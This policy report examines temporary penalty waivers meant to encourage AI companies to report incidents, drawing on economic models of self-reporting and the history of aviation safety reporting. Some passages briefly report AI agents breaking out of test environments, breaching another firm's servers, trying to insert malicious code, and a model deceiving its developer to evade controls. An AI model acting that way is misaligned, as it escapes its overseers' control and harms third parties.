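# No-penalty trial periods for AI incident and capability reporting

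## What a no-penalty trial period is

A no-penalty trial period is a limited time after a reporting rule takes effect during which the regulator waives some or all of the rule's penalties. Governments have begun to require AI developers to report accidents and dangerous events involving their systems, as well as what their newest models can do and how risky those capabilities are. Companies are wary of sharing this information because regulators or plaintiffs can use it against them. Waiving penalties for a year or so is one way to ease that worry. People disagree about whether this leads to better and franker reports. It may instead teach companies that thin reports are acceptable and delay holding anyone accountable for them.

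In November 2026, a White House task force on AI advised federal agencies to limit regulatory liability for twelve months, possibly longer, so that AI companies would report critical incidents, according to an unnamed official cited in *White House Urges Easing Liability to Encourage AI Disclosure* (Eastland, 2026). Reuters' *Trump's AI task force met Thursday, discussed AI-powered cyberattacks* (2026) described legal relief for a different group, the operators of critical infrastructure such as banks and energy companies. A bank that reports a break-in is in a very different position from a developer that reports having built the AI that broke in, so it matters who gets relief and from what liability.

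### Incident reports and capability reports

An incident report is an account of a harmful or dangerous event involving an AI system, which someone sends to an authority or publishes. Rules differ on what counts as an incident. According to *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026), the European Union's AI Act covers death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, breaches of obligations that protect fundamental rights, and serious harm to property or the environment. These are all harms that have already happened. California's law SB 53, which applies to frontier developers (the companies that train the most capable general-purpose models), also covers deaths, injuries and catastrophes, but it adds one case that doesn't require any harm: a model deceiving its own developer to get around the developer's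 controls, in a way that materially raises the risk of catastrophe.

Voluntary guidance that three US agencies published in October 2026 is broader still. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) explains that the guidance covers control incidents, in which an AI agent (a system that carries out tasks by itself) takes significant actions that nobody instructed and compromises the limits its operator had set. Such an incident counts even if no one outside the company is affected. The guidance also covers near misses, events that fell short of a control incident but made one foreseeable or imminent.

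The developer usually files the report. Under the EU AI Act, companies report on systems in high-risk uses to national authorities, and developers of the most powerful general-purpose models report to the EU's AI Office. For high-risk systems, the deadline is two days for a serious disruption of infrastructure, ten for a death and fifteen for other reportable incidents. In California, developers must report to the Office of Emergency Services within fifteen days, and must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, allows 72 hours, according to METR, a research group that evaluates AI models. The public may not see any of these reports. *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) notes that the EU authorities have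 no mandate to pool the reports or share them publicly, and that neither state law requires public disclosure of incidents.

A quick first report lets officials decide whether they need to step in. After that, incident reports are used both to learn how to prevent the next event and to hold someone responsible for the last one, and these purposes conflict. In *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, Wei and Heim (2025) looked at nine safety-critical industries in the United States and concluded that systems built for both purposes are rare. Such systems are rare because a company that expects a fine will not volunteer its mistakes to the agency that sets it.

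A capability report is a developer's account of what a model can do, what risks follow and how the developer manages them. It doesn't have to be prompted by an incident. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, a think tank's comparison of state and international rules for frontier AI, lists the usual contents: a published safety protocol, often partly redacted, an assessment of the model's potentially dangerous capabilities, and measures to prevent or reduce catastrophic outcomes. METR notes that in California the risks covered are help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, autonomous cyberattacks, AI systems that commit crimes such as assault or theft on their own, and systems that escape the control of their developers or users.

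Regulators read capability reports to judge whether the safeguards match the danger, and outside researchers read whatever the company publishes. Competitors may also read some of it. The Future of Life Institute (2025), an advocacy group, describes an agreement under which companies including Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI share information about "capabilities of concern" with one another, but it found it unclear how they use the agreement. This reporting does not duplicate the public collections of AI accidents. *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (2024) observed that the best-known collection, the AI Incident Database, recorded tangible harms from systems already in use and left out anticipated risks, vulnerabilities and near misses.

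Incident reports are also usually easier for outsiders to check than capability reports. An incident often leaves traces outside the company, such as a victim, a server log or a newspaper story. Reuters reported that some of the cases in which AI agents broke out of their test environments in 2026 came to light only because independent researchers had found them. A worrying result from an internal test, however, may leave no trace outside the company.

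### Five meanings of "no penalty"

Suppose a developer's agent breaks out of its test environment in March and gets into another company's server. The developer finds out in April and has fifteen days by law to report it, but files in June and leaves out that staff had switched off the monitoring.

The developer now faces two separate penalties, one for the event (the break-in) and one for the report (filed late and missing the fact about the monitoring). A regulator can waive either and keep the other, with nearly opposite effects. If it waives the penalty for the break-in, the developer has less to lose by telling the truth, and the penalty for a late or false report still gives it a reason to do so on time. If it waives only the reporting penalty, the developer is just as afraid to disclose the break-in and has less reason to report it accurately and on time. However, this second waiver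 does give companies that have never filed before some room for honest mistakes about forms and deadlines.

Aviation already combines incident reporting with leniency. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) waives the usual sanction for many unintentional violations if the pilot files a safety report within ten days. *Beyond Predictable Paths* (2026) cites Europe's Regulation 376/2014, which combines mandatory and voluntary reporting with a "just culture", in which honest mistakes go unpunished but gross negligence does not. The regulation also requires the removal of names. The paper takes the regulation as proof that a duty to report is compatible with leniency towards the person who reports.

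The idea of an event applies only loosely to capability reports, because a dangerous capability is not in itself an offence. The nearest equivalent is an unsafe act that the report reveals, such as a developer releasing a model without the safeguards it had promised.

Regulators can also offer confidentiality, which keeps a report from the public. This spares a company bad publicity and keeps its secrets from competitors, but the regulator may still act on the report. Some systems also hide the reporter's identity from the regulator. One example is the FAA's Aviation Safety Reporting System. Wei and Heim describe how NASA, which has no power over airlines, runs the system and removes identifying details from reports.

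A use limit is a rule that a report may not serve as evidence in enforcement or lawsuits. It does not forgive the event, so an agency that learns of the break-in from the victim can still bring a case without using the developer's report. Companies have good reason to want this limit because, as Hoefer notes, a candid report may set out what failed, when the company discovered it and what its engineers knew at the time, which is roughly the evidence a plaintiff or prosecutor would want. A federal agency's promise not to fine anyone does not by itself stop a state attorney general or an injured customer from suing, so the protection also depends on who grants it.

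Finally, filing can be voluntary, in which case companies have no duty to report and face no penalty for not reporting. Voluntary systems are useful alongside mandatory ones because, Wei and Heim argue, severe accidents are rare and much of what an industry can learn comes from problems and near misses that fall below any sensible threshold for mandatory reporting. Their weakness is that companies with the most to hide can choose not to take part.

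Any of the five can be permanent or temporary, but a temporary one needs to specify what must fall within its dates. A twelve-month waiver might cover events that happen within the twelve months, reports that arrive within them, or only decisions the regulator makes in that time. The difference matters for AI incidents because developers have often disclosed agent breakouts weeks or months after they occurred, according to Reuters. A company that discovers in month thirteen an incident its model caused in month eleven would want to know which reading applies before it writes anything down.

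### How the cases compare

Seven arrangements, most of them from outside AI, combine these features in different ways. Three come from American insurance. Each year, insurers file risk self-assessments, which cover threats to their own solvency, and market conduct statements, which contain data on how they treat customers and handle claims. In 2026, state regulators also tried out a questionnaire on how insurers use AI.

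| Case | Penalty for the event | Penalty for the report | Confidentiality | Use limit | Voluntary filing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US aviation reporting | Waived for many unintentional violations; permanent | None, as there is no duty to file | Names removed; permanent | Yes, with exceptions; permanent | Yes; permanent |
| Insurers' risk self-assessments | In force | None for practice filings; in force afterwards | Yes; permanent | Closed to private lawsuits; permanent | Practice filings only; temporary |
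| Insurers' market conduct statements | In force | Set by each state | For each company's data; permanent | None on regulators | No |
| Insurers' AI questionnaire | No binding waiver | Depends on the state | Depends on state law | Depends on state law | Depends on the state |
| EU rules for general-purpose AI | No fines under the AI Act until August 2026; temporary | No fines under the AI Act until August 2026; temporary | For reports to regulators; permanent | None | No, though the code of practice is optional |
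| California's SB 53 | In force | In force, up to $1 million per violation | For incident reports; permanent | None | No |
| White House proposal | Limits for 12 months or longer; temporary | Open | Open | Open | Open |

The aviation protections have no expiry date, meaning no date fixed in advance on which the waiver ends. Aviation can therefore show what people report when they feel safe, but not what they do after a regulator removes the protection. The table includes California as the opposite case, because its penalties applied from the start.

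### Candour, quality and the number of reports

Candour is a company's willingness to disclose unfavourable facts that the reader could not easily find otherwise. Quality is how complete, accurate and useful its disclosures are. For example, one developer might submit a punctual, accurate forty-page report with every field completed, but omit a test that went badly. Another might send four clumsy lines admitting that its monitoring was off for three weeks. The first report is of higher quality, but a regulator would probably prefer the second because it is more candid.

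A trial period can improve the quality of companies' reports without making them more candid, or the reverse. A regulator's comments on practice filings may teach companies how to fill in a report, but they don't give companies a reason to include bad news. Protection from punishment gives them that reason but doesn't teach them how to report well. A regulator can judge much of a report's quality by reading it, but needs another source to compare it with to judge its candour.

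Loose rules make matters worse, because a company can keep quiet and still claim to have complied. Wei and Heim give the example of the US road safety regulator, which was unclear about which documents on defects carmakers had to hand over. Manufacturers denied that there were defects and gave misleading and confusing answers, and one later recalled cars for exactly the faults the regulator had identified. Wei and Heim also cite Kesari (2023), who studied state laws that exempted encrypted data from breach reporting rules. Companies stayed silent even when the thieves had also taken the encryption key. In states that closed this loophole, consumer complaints about data breaches fell by 13.1%.

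Reports may increase after a regulator waives penalties because more has gone wrong, because people have become more willing to report it, or because the rule now covers more. A higher count alone therefore doesn't show that the waiver succeeded. Mengesha and colleagues divide the first possibility into wider use of AI systems and more harm per use. If use and incidents both double, the systems have not necessarily become more dangerous.

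Recorded errors in which US air traffic controllers let aircraft come too close together rose from 1,234 in fiscal year 2009 to 1,887 in fiscal year 2010. The FAA, which had recently started a non-punitive reporting programme for controllers, attributed most of the rise to better reporting. *FAA's Efforts To Track and Mitigate Air Traffic Losses of Separation* (2013) records that the Department of Transportation's inspector general accepted only part of that explanation. At the centres that handle high-altitude traffic, equipment had for years detected such errors automatically, whatever controllers chose to report. Errors there also rose, from 353 to 489, so some of the overall increase was real.

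Changing the definition of an incident can outweigh other influences on the number reported. In fiscal year 2008 the FAA adopted an international definition of a runway incursion that included every mistake on the airport surface, even when no other aircraft or vehicle was nearby. The US Department of Transportation expected the total to triple as a result. Counting near misses could have a similar effect on AI figures. In one hospital study that Wei and Heim cite, 82% of the reported safety incidents had caused no harm, so a rule limited to actual harm would have missed them.

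AI law has already had a shift of this sort. Sidhu and colleagues note that an earlier version of New York's RAISE Act tied safety incidents to the death or serious injury of at least 100 people or to a billion dollars in damage. The final version uses California's definition, under which a single injury can be enough if a developer has lost control of its model. If New York had changed the definition and waived penalties in the same year, no one could have told from the number of reports alone which change had led to them.

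## Three views on whether to waive penalties at the start

Most people who write about AI incident reporting accept that companies keep quiet when a report can only hurt them, but they disagree about the remedy. Some would suspend penalties for a year or so while everyone learns the rules, and others would enforce the rules immediately. A third group would permanently shield honest reporters and punish anyone who hides an incident. Several writers hold parts of more than one position, and the White House task force moved from one position to another within about five weeks.

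### Waive penalties for a fixed time

The first argument for a trial period is that the rules are new. Wei and Heim found no consensus on what an AI incident is as of July 2025. A year later, Sidhu and colleagues still listed basic questions as open, such as whether a recurring failure is one incident or many, and how to count harm from one model across many separate deployments. They also asked how to check that a new definition is useful. A company that gets one of these questions wrong in the first year may have interpreted an unclear rule reasonably, in which case a fine would teach it little.

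Companies also need practice. A developer has to notice an incident before it can file within 72 hours, and its automated monitors will miss some. Sidhu and colleagues cite research by Yan and colleagues (2025) on generative AI cloud services, where people rather than monitors reported 38.3% of incidents. Developers need a process for getting a customer's complaint or an engineer's suspicion to the person who files with the state, and their first attempts will probably go badly.

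Fear of liability can also lead companies to conceal problems. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), a blueprint for insuring AI agents, describes how insurers and policyholders who want to limit their exposure sometimes prefer lawyers to safety engineers and bury forensic findings that might serve as evidence of negligence. The paper cites signs of this in cyber insurance and says there is no reason AI would be different.

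The White House task force is the most prominent supporter of a fixed term. It offers relief to companies that voluntarily report in good faith, as Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026) reports. According to *White House Eases AI Liability to Boost Incident Reporting*, a news post by the software company Emergent, the reasoning is that the old standards for regulatory action may be outdated and may discourage companies from sharing information.

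*Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a policy brief from the AI governance think tank GovAI, recommends piloting safe harbours, which protect a company from penalties if it meets set conditions. The pilot is meant to encourage early and candid reports. The brief also recommends extending mandatory reporting to near misses and to incidents during training, evaluation and internal use. GovAI's pilot would therefore accompany a duty to report, whereas the task force's offer is for companies that report voluntarily.

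The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, also worries about scaring companies off. It argues that voluntary channels suit minor incidents and early warnings better, and that a mandatory rule with very broad triggers could discourage companies from sharing them. That is a reason to keep the reporting duty narrow, which a regulator could do without waiving penalties.

### Enforce from the first day

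Opponents of a waiver worry that companies will learn to file thin reports in the first year. If a thin report draws no response, the company will use it as the template for the next one. A regulator that has accepted thin reports will also find it awkward to start rejecting them. And the relief may not end on time, since the companies that benefit from it have a year to argue for more, and the task force has already left room for a longer term.

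Meanwhile, incidents continue. Besides the breakouts from test environments, GovAI lists agents that tried to insert malicious code into an open-source project. Outsiders need to hear about these incidents quickly. Hoefer recounts that Philadelphia's police complained of waiting roughly two months to learn that an Anthropic model had sent them a false tip. But most of that delay came before Anthropic had noticed the tip, so a fine for late filing would not have shortened it much.

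Some of the support for immediate liability comes from the same administration. Eastland (2026), in *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue*, reported that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and former White House AI adviser David Sacks think existing liability law would work better than new rules. On October 9, the task force warned developers to disclose incidents immediately and said delayed notification "will not be tolerated". It recommended limits on liability the following month.

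The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) comments on a proposed framework in which a government centre evaluates each model before release. The centre can't block a release, and a developer may release its model if the evaluators miss their deadline. The institute regards liability for severe harms, "with no blanket safe harbor", as the backstop for the developer's other duties. Because the centre has so little power over releases, a general waiver of penalties would remove much of the remaining pressure on developers to meet those duties.

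If penalties apply from the first day, there may be little law to enforce. Johnson (2026) found in *The legal questions raised by agentic AI hacks* that some experts and policymakers want AI companies to face consequences when their agents hack someone, but existing law is unclear on how to impose them. Lawmakers and lawyers are debating whether to use the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (the main US anti-hacking law), the powers of the Federal Trade Commission or a new statute. Eastland quotes Ben Hayum of the Center for a New American Security, who considers it unsettled whether developers or users are responsible for what models do.

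California's reporting rule has the same gap. Its penalties were in force when OpenAI agents breached Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. GovAI notes that state officials said the incident fell below the threshold for mandatory reporting. Neither strict enforcement nor a complete waiver of penalties would therefore have affected whether it was reported.

### Protect honest reports permanently and punish concealment

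Under the third view, the rule would permanently reduce the penalty for an honest failure that a company reports to a regulator, but would punish concealment from the day it takes effect. Independent Australia, an online magazine, argues that organisations will hide near misses if disclosure brings only punishment, so the rules should distinguish responsible reporting from concealment.

*Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) sets out conditions that keep such protection narrow. A company that finds a violation through systematic auditing, discloses it promptly and corrects it can receive a reduced penalty or immunity, except in certain serious or bad-faith cases. *Beyond Predictable Paths* proposes similar protection for incident reports under the EU AI Act, modeled on European aviation. It also warns that concern about exposing intellectual property contributed to under-reporting under the Biological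 Weapons Convention.

This group cares about whether protections are permanent because a report can have consequences years after a company files it. An engineer who reports today that a colleague switched off the monitoring will want to know what happens to the document if there is a lawsuit in three years.

*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) argues that reporting systems may work better for risks that reporters have an interest in exposing, or when regulators combine them with safe harbours. A developer may be glad to warn everyone about a flaw in software that the whole industry uses, but it has no such interest in revealing that it skipped a safety test. This suggests that protection would make the most difference in cases like the second, where the developer needs an incentive to report. The report also suggests a mixed system, with mandatory reporting for developers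 and voluntary reporting for the businesses and people who use their models.

For near misses, *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026) proposes liability protection or "good faith" credits with regulators. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) found no instrument that imposes a binding duty to report a near miss, so some inducement is needed. The same survey describes two Indian documents that deliberately separate reporting from punishment. One sets out a plan for a national incident database whose contributors face no threat of penalty. The other recommends that financial regulators take a "tolerant, good-faith approach" so that firms disclose in time. Both offer only leniency, whereas supporters of narrow protection would also want a penalty for firms that fail to report.

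SAFE, a proposed reporting framework for AI agents, sets firm deadlines and offers companies nothing in exchange for meeting them. According to TinyFish's newsletter item *Flight recorders without immunity*, a company would tell the affected organisation immediately and exposed customers within 72 hours, file a confidential report within four business days, publish preliminary findings within 30 days and report on its repairs within 90. The proposal contains no legal safe harbour and names no independent body to hold the data. TinyFish expects companies to respond in their own interest.

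### The economics of self-reporting

*Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior* (Kaplow and Shavell, 1994) gives economists' standard account of when people will report their own harmful acts. In its model, a regulator examines people with probability p, and anyone it catches pays a sanction s. Someone who reports the act pays r instead and isn't examined. A person who cares only about the average amount they pay will report if r is no greater than p × s. If the sanction is $1 million and the regulator catches two offenders in five, that person will accept any charge for reporting up to $400,000.

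Kaplow and Shavell showed that the regulator does best to set r equal to p × s. Offenders then expect to pay the same as they would without the option to report, so the law deters them as much as before. But they all come forward, and the regulator saves the cost of examining them. When Kaplow and Shavell allowed for several kinds of harm, the best scheme had the largest possible penalty for lying and no extra penalty for telling the truth. It also directed the most examinations at people who reported having done nothing.

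A company with an AI incident faces a similar choice. Let E be the sanction for the event, L the cost of publicity and lawsuits, F the fine for not reporting, and q the chance that a concealed incident comes out. Reporting costs E + L. Concealing costs E + L + F if the truth emerges and nothing if it doesn't. The company therefore reports if

E + L ≤ q(E + L + F).

Suppose E + L is $0.5 million, F is $1 million and q is 0.4. The table shows the result for these values and for cases where the regulator changes the penalties or the incident is easier to hide.

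| Arrangement | q | Cost of reporting | Expected cost of concealing | Company's choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All penalties in force | 0.4 | $0.5m | $0.6m | Reports |
| F waived | 0.4 | $0.5m | $0.2m | Conceals |
| F in force, E waived and L removed for those who report | 0.4 | Almost nothing | $0.6m | Reports |
| All penalties in force | 0.1 | $0.5m | $0.15m | Conceals |
| F in force, E waived and L removed for those who report | 0.1 | Almost nothing | $0.15m | Reports |

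Without F, the company bears the full cost E + L if it reports, but only risks that cost if it conceals. It will therefore conceal, whatever the values of E and L, unless discovery is certain.

In the example, enforcement from the first day works when q, the chance of discovery, is 0.4 and fails when it is 0.1. To make the company report, the fine F has to be at least (E + L)(1 − q)/q, which is one and a half times the cost of reporting when q is 0.4 and nine times when q is 0.1. The example's $1 million fine is also the most that California can charge for a violation. If publicity and lawsuits would cost a large developer $50 million, the fine would have to be $75 million even when q is 0.4. Waiving a $1 million fine for a year may therefore change very little for the richest companies, because the fine was already too small to make them report.

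A voluntary scheme has no F, but it can still work if only companies that report are protected. The result depends largely on how much of L the protection covers. Suppose $0.2 million of the half-million is the sanction and $0.3 million is publicity and lawsuits. If an agency can forgive the sanction but not the rest, reporting costs $0.3 million and concealing costs an expected 0.4 × $0.5 million, or $0.2 million, so the company conceals. If the law also kept the report out of the newspapers and the courts, the company would report.

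However, full protection gives a company less reason to prevent incidents, because it can report them at almost no cost. Kaplow and Shavell note that their analysis also applies to accidents, where a firm can take precautions but can't guarantee that they will work, so the problem arises even when the harm is unintended. They propose making companies that report pay something. In the example, the company would still report if it had to pay up to $0.6 million when q is 0.4, or up to $0.15 million when q is 0.1.

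Leniency should therefore depend on how easily the company could have kept the secret. Kaplow and Shavell would give a large reduction to someone who confesses when the police have little evidence, and a small one to someone who confesses when the police have nearly solved the case. A developer that reports a worrying event inside its own systems would deserve generous treatment, while one that reports a break-in the day before the victim does would deserve much less. This reasoning is a stronger argument for punishing concealment than for giving complete immunity to those who report.

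### What the model leaves out

A single figure for L oversimplifies reputation. A company publicly caught hiding an incident will usually suffer more than one that admitted it, which favours reporting. But the first company in an industry to be frank may look more dangerous than its silent rivals. The model also omits conscience, and some executives will report because they think people at risk ought to know.

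A company and its employees may also have different incentives to report. The economists Angelucci and Han point out that schemes for corporate reporting reduce the company's sanction and often also protect the employees involved. Schemes for employees to report on their own are rare and don't systematically address the company's sanction. An engineer who expects to lose her job over a mistake may hide it from her employer, which then can't report it.

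Employees who speak out raise q, and this may matter more than the size of the fine. In the table, raising q from 0.1 to 0.4 is enough to make a company report instead of conceal, even with penalties unchanged. CSIS found whistleblower protections in most of the frontier AI frameworks it compared, but not in New York's RAISE Act.

The largest omission for a new rule is uncertainty about what counts as an incident. Suppose the company in the example thinks there is only a 50% chance that the regulator would class the event as reportable. The fine it expects if the truth comes out falls from $1 million to $0.5 million. Concealing the event then costs $0.4 million, so the company stays silent. A clearer definition would lead it to report without a larger fine.

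Unclear rules also make fines less fair. In Kaplow and Shavell's model, every guilty party confesses, so anyone who pays the penalty for hiding something is an innocent person whom the regulator has misjudged. Real companies do conceal things, but misjudgements are most likely when a definition is new. This is probably the best theoretical argument for going easy on reporting errors in the first year. It applies to honest mistakes about the rule, not to a company that knew it had to report and chose not to.

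Some of the remaining failures to report are due to ignorance. Kaplow and Shavell give the example of a firm that doesn't realise a chemical it uses is toxic and subject to regulation. A developer with poor monitoring is in the same position, and a fine for failing to report known incidents could even reward it for not looking.

### Where the views part

Much of the dispute is about whether companies withhold unfavourable facts mainly because they fear punishment. If so, protecting them from penalties should lead them to disclose more. If they withhold facts because they don't expect to be found out, a higher chance of detection or a larger fine would be more effective. Aviation has decades of experience with protected reports from pilots and controllers who had something to lose by reporting.

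Supporters of a trial period expect reports to improve as companies learn from comments on their early filings. Opponents reply that companies learn fastest when a bad report has consequences. Both could be right about different companies, since a developer that has never filed may need instruction, while one with a large legal department may only need an incentive to report well.

It is harder to settle by argument whether early reports set a baseline that later reports stay close to. TinyFish's *What the evidence list actually defines* raises this problem in connection with SAFE, a proposal backed by over 120 organisations. SAFE names nine categories of evidence that a company must preserve, including prompts, permissions and human approvals. TinyFish argues that an event which leaves no such evidence becomes invisible to institutions. That could also happen under full enforcement. A trial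 period makes the problem worse if the regulator accepts whatever arrives, but it might help if the regulator uses the year to revise the form.

The parties also disagree about whether reports should be confidential. Confidentiality reduces L, which encourages companies to report, but publicity is one of the few things that push them to improve. CircleID's *Safe for Whom?* argues that an AI version of NASA's confidential reporting system for aviation will succeed only if the reports produce public lessons. The essay is by a private pilot who used NASA's system after he misheard a controller and briefly entered restricted airspace. Independent Australia suggests a compromise in which regulators receive the full report and the public gets a standardised summary.

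None of this helps if companies don't believe the promise. They have watched the task force switch from threats to leniency in about five weeks, and it could switch back. Constantin (2026), in *Trump AI task force targets AI-powered cyberattack reporting*, noted in November that the US law behind cybersecurity information sharing was due to expire the following month. In the worked example, a company with full protection and no duty to report would come forward only if it put the chance of a broken promise at 40% or less. With the $1 million fine in force, it would report even if it expected the government to break its promise. A duty to report can therefore make up for a doubtful promise, which is a problem for any scheme that relies on voluntary reports.

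Finally, the views differ on what is lost by delaying penalties for a year. Supporters of a trial see it as time spent building a system that works, while opponents see a year of incidents for which nobody is held accountable. The loss depends partly on whether the waiver ends on the date set by law and partly on what the regulator can do in the meantime. An agency that suspends fines but can still order a developer to shut down a dangerous system has given up much less than one that can only read the reports.

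## Does protection from punishment bring out more reports? Evidence from aviation

For most of the time since 1968, American pilots and controllers have been able to report their own mistakes under some form of protection. The terms have changed several times, so we can compare what people reported under each version. The only version with an expiry date is the closest thing in aviation to a trial period.

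### Immunity with an end date, 1968 to 1971

In the 1960s the FAA was hearing that pilots kept quiet about near midair collisions because they feared punishment for rules they might have broken. It responded with a one-year study that began on January 1, 1968. If anyone reported a near collision, the FAA would take no action against anyone involved, even if its own investigation later found a violation. The policy made no exception for deliberate violations. Anyone who reported could also ask the FAA in writing to keep the report from the public.

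The FAA's analysis of the first year covered 2,230 incidents and classed about half of them as hazardous. In a circular to pilots, *Near Midair Collision Reporting* (1968), the FAA called reporting under the policy successful and extended the policy for a year because the analysis wasn't finished. In a later edition, *Near Midair Collision Reporting* (1969), it added two more years, bringing the original one-year waiver to four, so that it could measure the effect of any changes it made as a result of the analysis. Both the near collision and the report had to fall within the waiver's dates, so on a literal reading a pilot who had a close call on the last evening had only a few hours to report it.

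The immunity ended on December 31, 1971. The FAA's *Near Midair Collision Reporting* (1972) told pilots that the agency still wanted their reports and would respond with corrective action, not discipline. Pilots seem to have put little weight on this. Eisenbraun's law journal article *The Aviation Safety Reporting System* (1980) says that the number of reports "fell dramatically" and that the FAA abandoned the programme because it was learning nothing useful.

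This is the most direct evidence that people report less when a waiver ends, but it is weaker than it first appears. Eisenbraun gave no figures and relied on testimony to Congress by John Winant, the head of a business aviation association, who was then arguing for keeping a later immunity. Eisenbraun also wrote that the FAA revoked the immunity after about a year, but the agency's circulars show that it lasted four years. On the day the immunity ended, the FAA also cancelled the postage-free reporting form and issued new instructions that no longer mentioned the option of keeping a report from the public.

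Later figures are consistent with a lasting drop. GAO, the congressional audit agency, counted 2,610 reported near collisions from 1986 through 1988, or 870 a year, about 40% of the 1968 total. By then, however, pilots could report to NASA instead, so some of the missing reports may have gone there.

The FAA's record-keeping also affected the count. In *Aviation Safety*, a report for Congress, Moore (1987) wrote that the FAA had dismissed three-quarters of its controllers after a strike in 1981 and then cited a fall in near-collision reports as a sign that flying was as safe as before. A consumer group obtained the raw reports from three of the FAA's nine regions and found many that the agency had never entered in its database. The FAA later raised its total for 1983 from 286 to 475 and its total for 1984 from 299 to 589. Pilots had been reporting more near collisions every year, without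 immunity, while the agency told the public that reports were falling.

Even a large number of reports can give a misleading picture of where the danger is. Most of the hazardous incidents that pilots reported in 1968 took place in crowded airspace near large airports with air traffic control. But the National Transportation Safety Board found that most of that year's 38 collisions happened at or near airports without air traffic control. One likely reason for the mismatch is that pilots who were already talking to a controller found it easier to report, which immunity does not change.

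### A different recipient

On December 1, 1974, Trans World Airlines (TWA) Flight 514 hit a mountain in northern Virginia, killing all 92 people on board. The crew had taken a controller's clearance to approach the airport as permission to descend, and descended too early. According to Connell (2017), in *NASA Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS)*, the investigation found that a United Airlines crew had misunderstood air traffic control in the same way six weeks earlier and narrowly missed the same mountain. AOPA's *NASA ASRS Reports*, a legal guide from an association of private pilots, describes the underlying problem as a lack of information sharing. Waiving penalties would not have solved this without a way to get one airline's warning to another airline's pilots.

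The FAA started a reporting programme in April 1975, again waiving discipline, and ran it for about a year with almost no result. Most aviation organisations opposed it. Eisenbraun traced their distrust to the near-collision study, whose participants believed the FAA had manipulated or left out the data they gave it.

The FAA then asked NASA to receive the reports, and the programme became the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) in April 1976. Reports rose about tenfold. Since the FAA had offered to waive discipline under both arrangements, the waiver alone can't explain the increase. NASA had no power to punish pilots and no air traffic system to defend. The FAA had also agreed to keep the names of airlines and aircraft models out of the database, and the pilots' and controllers' unions then recommended the system to their members. NASA's *Case for Confidential Incident Reporting* gives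 much of the credit to an advisory committee from across the industry, whose members helped to design the system and then promoted it.

ASRS received 1,464 reports in its first quarter and sent out 130 bulletins about possible hazards, according to the quarterly summary *NASA aviation safety reporting system*. Its designers had expected about 2,000 reports a year, but more than 5,000 came in. About 70% revealed human error, and a NASA official told Congress that people often described mistakes they wouldn't admit to anyone else. His testimony is a good sign of candour, although NASA ran the system.

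Some of the reports led to quick corrections. One pilot approaching Las Vegas on a moonless night was told he could descend to 3,500 feet. He asked at least three times for the minimum safe altitude before a controller told him it was 4,800 feet. His was the second report of this kind, so NASA alerted the FAA, which changed its procedures there.

### How the protection works

Suppose a pilot misreads her instruments and climbs 500 feet above her assigned altitude. She has ten days to send a report to NASA, which runs the reporting system with FAA money. Retired air traffic controllers and mechanics, along with active or retired pilots, read the report. NASA doesn't allow these readers to have continuing jobs with the FAA or an airline.

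NASA first checks whether the report describes an accident or a crime. If it does, it gets no protection, and NASA passes it on to the responsible agency with the pilot's name attached. Otherwise, an analyst may phone the pilot for more detail. NASA then removes everything that could identify her, normally within 72 hours according to the FAA's *Advisory Circular 00-46D*. It returns the strip of the form that carries her name, stamped as proof that she filed.

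The FAA is not allowed to use her report to discipline her, but it could still learn about the climb from radar or the controller and open a case on that evidence. If it finds she broke a rule, she can produce the strip and avoid a fine or the suspension of her licence, but the finding stays on her record. To qualify for this waiver, she must have acted inadvertently, and the FAA must not have found her in violation during the previous five years. The waiver doesn't cover events that show she lacked the competence or qualifications to fly.

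Shackelford's *Intentional Operation of Aircraft Into IMC Negates Sanction Waiver*, a law firm article, describes a pilot who filed his report on time but lost the waiver under the exclusion of deliberate acts, because he had intentionally flown into conditions that required flying by instruments.

ASRS therefore has three protections: the removal of names, a limit on how the report can be used, and a waiver of the penalty for the event. A pilot whose mistake nobody else noticed benefits mainly from the first two, because the FAA never learns who she is. The waiver matters when someone else noticed the mistake.

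### The fight over immunity in 1979

The waiver was originally much broader. A single report protected everyone involved in an incident, including people who hadn't filed and might not have known that anyone had. In March 1979 Langhorne Bond, the head of the FAA, proposed ending the waiver while keeping reports anonymous.

Bond told Congress that the FAA had completed 324 enforcement actions against airline pilots in 1976 and 1977 and had been unable to take another 116, about a quarter of the total, because of the waiver. He said at least one airline had handed out blank forms and told its pilots to file whenever they might have come close to a violation. He also argued that the FAA already knew about most of the problems ASRS identified, and that the agency's own data were more recent and easier to verify.

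His critics accepted that some people abused the waiver but disputed how much harm this did. Congressman John Burton found that about 28% of the lost enforcement cases were lost because the FAA didn't ask NASA within 45 days whether anyone had filed a report. In another 40%, he found faults in the FAA's equipment or procedures. NASA's managers looked at about 3,300 of the FAA's queries from 1978 and found a matching report for only 175. The waiver didn't apply to 21 of those, but FAA staff apparently dropped the cases anyway because they didn't know the rules.

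The reaction also showed how easily people misunderstand a change to a promise like this. Bond's proposal would have kept ASRS reports from the FAA, yet the president of the airline pilots' union warned that nobody would provide details the FAA could use to build a case against them. Burton asked Bond whether he could assume that ordinary users would understand the difference.

The two sides compromised on terms close to today's, which give the waiver only to the person who files. Nobody published a clean comparison of reports before and after the change. But *The US Aviation Safety Reporting System* (1997) put the number of reports at 32,000 a year, about six times the early rate, so the narrower waiver clearly didn't ruin the system. Growth in air traffic and wider knowledge of the system probably account for some of the increase. People may be willing to report with less immunity, as Bond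 argued, but only if they stay anonymous, as his critics argued.

### Committees that decide case by case

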